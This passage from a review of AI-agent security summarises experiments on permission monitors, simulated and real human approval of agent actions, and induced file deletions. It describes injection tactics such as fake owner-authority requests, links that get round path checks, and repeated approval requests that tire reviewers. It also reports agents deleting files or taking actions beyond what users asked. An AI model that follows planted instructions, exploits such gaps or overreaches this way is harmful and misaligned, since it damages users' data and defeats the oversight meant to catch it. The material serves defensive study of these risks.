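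These results probably understate how much a monitor reduces task completion in practice, because the researchers wrote all 13 tasks and knew which actions each required. An agent defended by Progent, which generated its rules from the user's request, completed far fewer of AgentDyn's tasks than an undefended agent.

### What the simulation assumes

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated situations that they did not test with real models. The tools and monitors were still working code, but a formula decided whether the model obeyed an attack:

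P(obey) = σ(a + u + bs − d).

Here a is the model's general tendency to obey, u is an adjustment for the task, s is the strength of the attack, b is how much that strength matters, and d is the effect of the prompt defence. The function σ, also used in SecAlign's formula, turns the sum into a probability.

The formula implies that stronger attacks always work better. The researchers tested this on the smaller model with six attacks they had ranked by strength. From weakest to strongest, the success rates were 4.2%, 20.8%, 50.0%, 4.2%, 0% and 4.2%, so they rejected the assumption. The most successful attack said that the document's owner required the action, while an urgent system notice hardly ever worked. This fits Rahman and Kim's finding that a routine-sounding request can succeed where an overt attack fails.

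The simulation also assumed that prompt defences weaken as an attacker persists, which led to a 100% success rate against all of them. In the experiment, the estimated success rate against the larger model was 0% after ten attempts, which contradicts this assumption for fixed attacks. An attacker who adapted to the detector might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

The monitor results depend much less on these assumptions. When the researchers replaced the formula with measured success rates, attacks on the strictest monitor still succeeded in 7.7% of cases after ten attempts.

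The worst case in the simulation is a compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every variant, so prompt defences fail completely against it. Behind the strictest monitor, it achieved an unauthorised effect in 23.1% of cases, or three tasks out of 13. None of these effects counted as severe on the researchers' scale, where writing a file scores 3 out of 10 and sending out confidential data scores 10. But the score depends only on the tool used, so a false pressure report scores 3 even if somebody relies on it to operate dangerous equipment.

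### Missing rules

The researchers then removed some of the monitor's rules at random. The table shows the average harm that a compromised model could cause on the same ten-point scale. In the last column, a simulated person also reviews certain calls, including any call that would have an effect once the system has registered untrusted text.

| Share of rules present | Strictest monitor | With human review |
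|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Harm more than doubled when a fifth of the rules were missing. Human review helped at every level except the last, but it did not make up for a policy with large gaps.

The exact figures depend on what happens when a rule is missing. Harm reaches its maximum when there are no rules, so the simulation evidently allows any call that the remaining rules do not forbid. With fail-safe defaults, the monitor would block those calls, and missing rules would mostly prevent legitimate work.

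### Human approval in the simulation

The simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ.

L is the average number of harmless requests per task, which tire the reviewer, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, but one who has already seen ten requests catches 44%, even if L is zero.

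Without a monitor, a compromised model that kept asking for approval always got a severe action through if the reviewer tired, and did so in 92.6% of cases if the reviewer never tired. A reviewer with a 10% chance of missing each of 25 requests would produce about the same rate as the latter. Limiting the model to one request per task reduced the rate to 17.3%, because the system automatically refused the rest.

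With the strictest monitor in place, asking a person to approve only the most dangerous actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. Asking about permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text was more useful. It reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required about one request for every two ordinary tasks. Narisetty and colleagues propose counting such requests when comparing defences, since each one also gives an attacker a chance to deceive the person approving it.

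### What people actually approve

Real reviewers do much worse than the simulated one. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces.

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
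| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface shows in one view that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, that it would go to the auditor, and that the user had set a restriction to totals. People did better with more information, but whether the new arrangement helped is less certain. After adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with the last interface than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

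Even with the best interface, people missed more than 20% of unsafe requests, compared with 10% for a fresh reviewer in the simulation. The study may also have made people unusually alert, because half of the requests were unsafe and each person saw only 12. In ordinary work, harmful requests are rare and attention can fade, as it did among Claude Code's users.

Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. Some approved each action separately, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

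The participants who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The agent overreached without planted text in this study, but an attacker could benefit from the same approvals.

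Some users avoid the decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work, so a product should not treat it as evidence of growing trust.

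### Induced deletions within a permitted folder

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows the difference between checking a permission and checking what the user wants. Its experiment concerns file deletion, not exfiltration, and used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox with two outside checks.

The first check protects the agent's memory. Trusted software computes a code from each record's content and a secret key, and attaches it to the record. The monitor recomputes the code before the model can read the record, so an attacker without the key cannot forge or alter a record unnoticed. The monitor also rejects old and reused records. It rejected all 750 invalid records that Leong submitted. This shows that the check worked on those records, but not how well it would resist an attacker who studies the system.

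The second check requires a permission for each deletion. In one set of trials, the agent had permission to delete files only in a temporary folder. A trusted tool had correctly signed a record containing an attacker's request, so the record passed the first check. When the request named files in the temporary folder, the agent deleted some of them in 31 of 42 trials. The permission covered those files, and the monitor could not detect that the user did not want them deleted. A permission to email an approved recipient has the same gap, as in the example of the accountant and the payroll.

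The agents also made 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder, and the monitor blocked all of them. In 34 of these, the request used a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. A check that compared only the text of the file path would have allowed all 34, but the monitor first followed each link to its target. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same kind of hardening necessary.

The monitor allowed legitimate deletions in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures occurred because the test cut off Claude's answers after 500 tokens. With a higher limit, legitimate deletions succeeded in 144 trials, but induced deletions also rose, from 31 trials to 36. A model that is better at completing permitted actions can therefore also complete more of the attacker's requests.

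Leong first published the study in August 2026 and corrected it heavily in October. In the new version, Leong withdrew several claims, including that the models had recognised forged authority before acting on it and that Leong had notified the vendors. The 31 of 42 figure comes from the October sandbox tests. Leong has not released the code or data for these tests, and nobody has independently repeated them.
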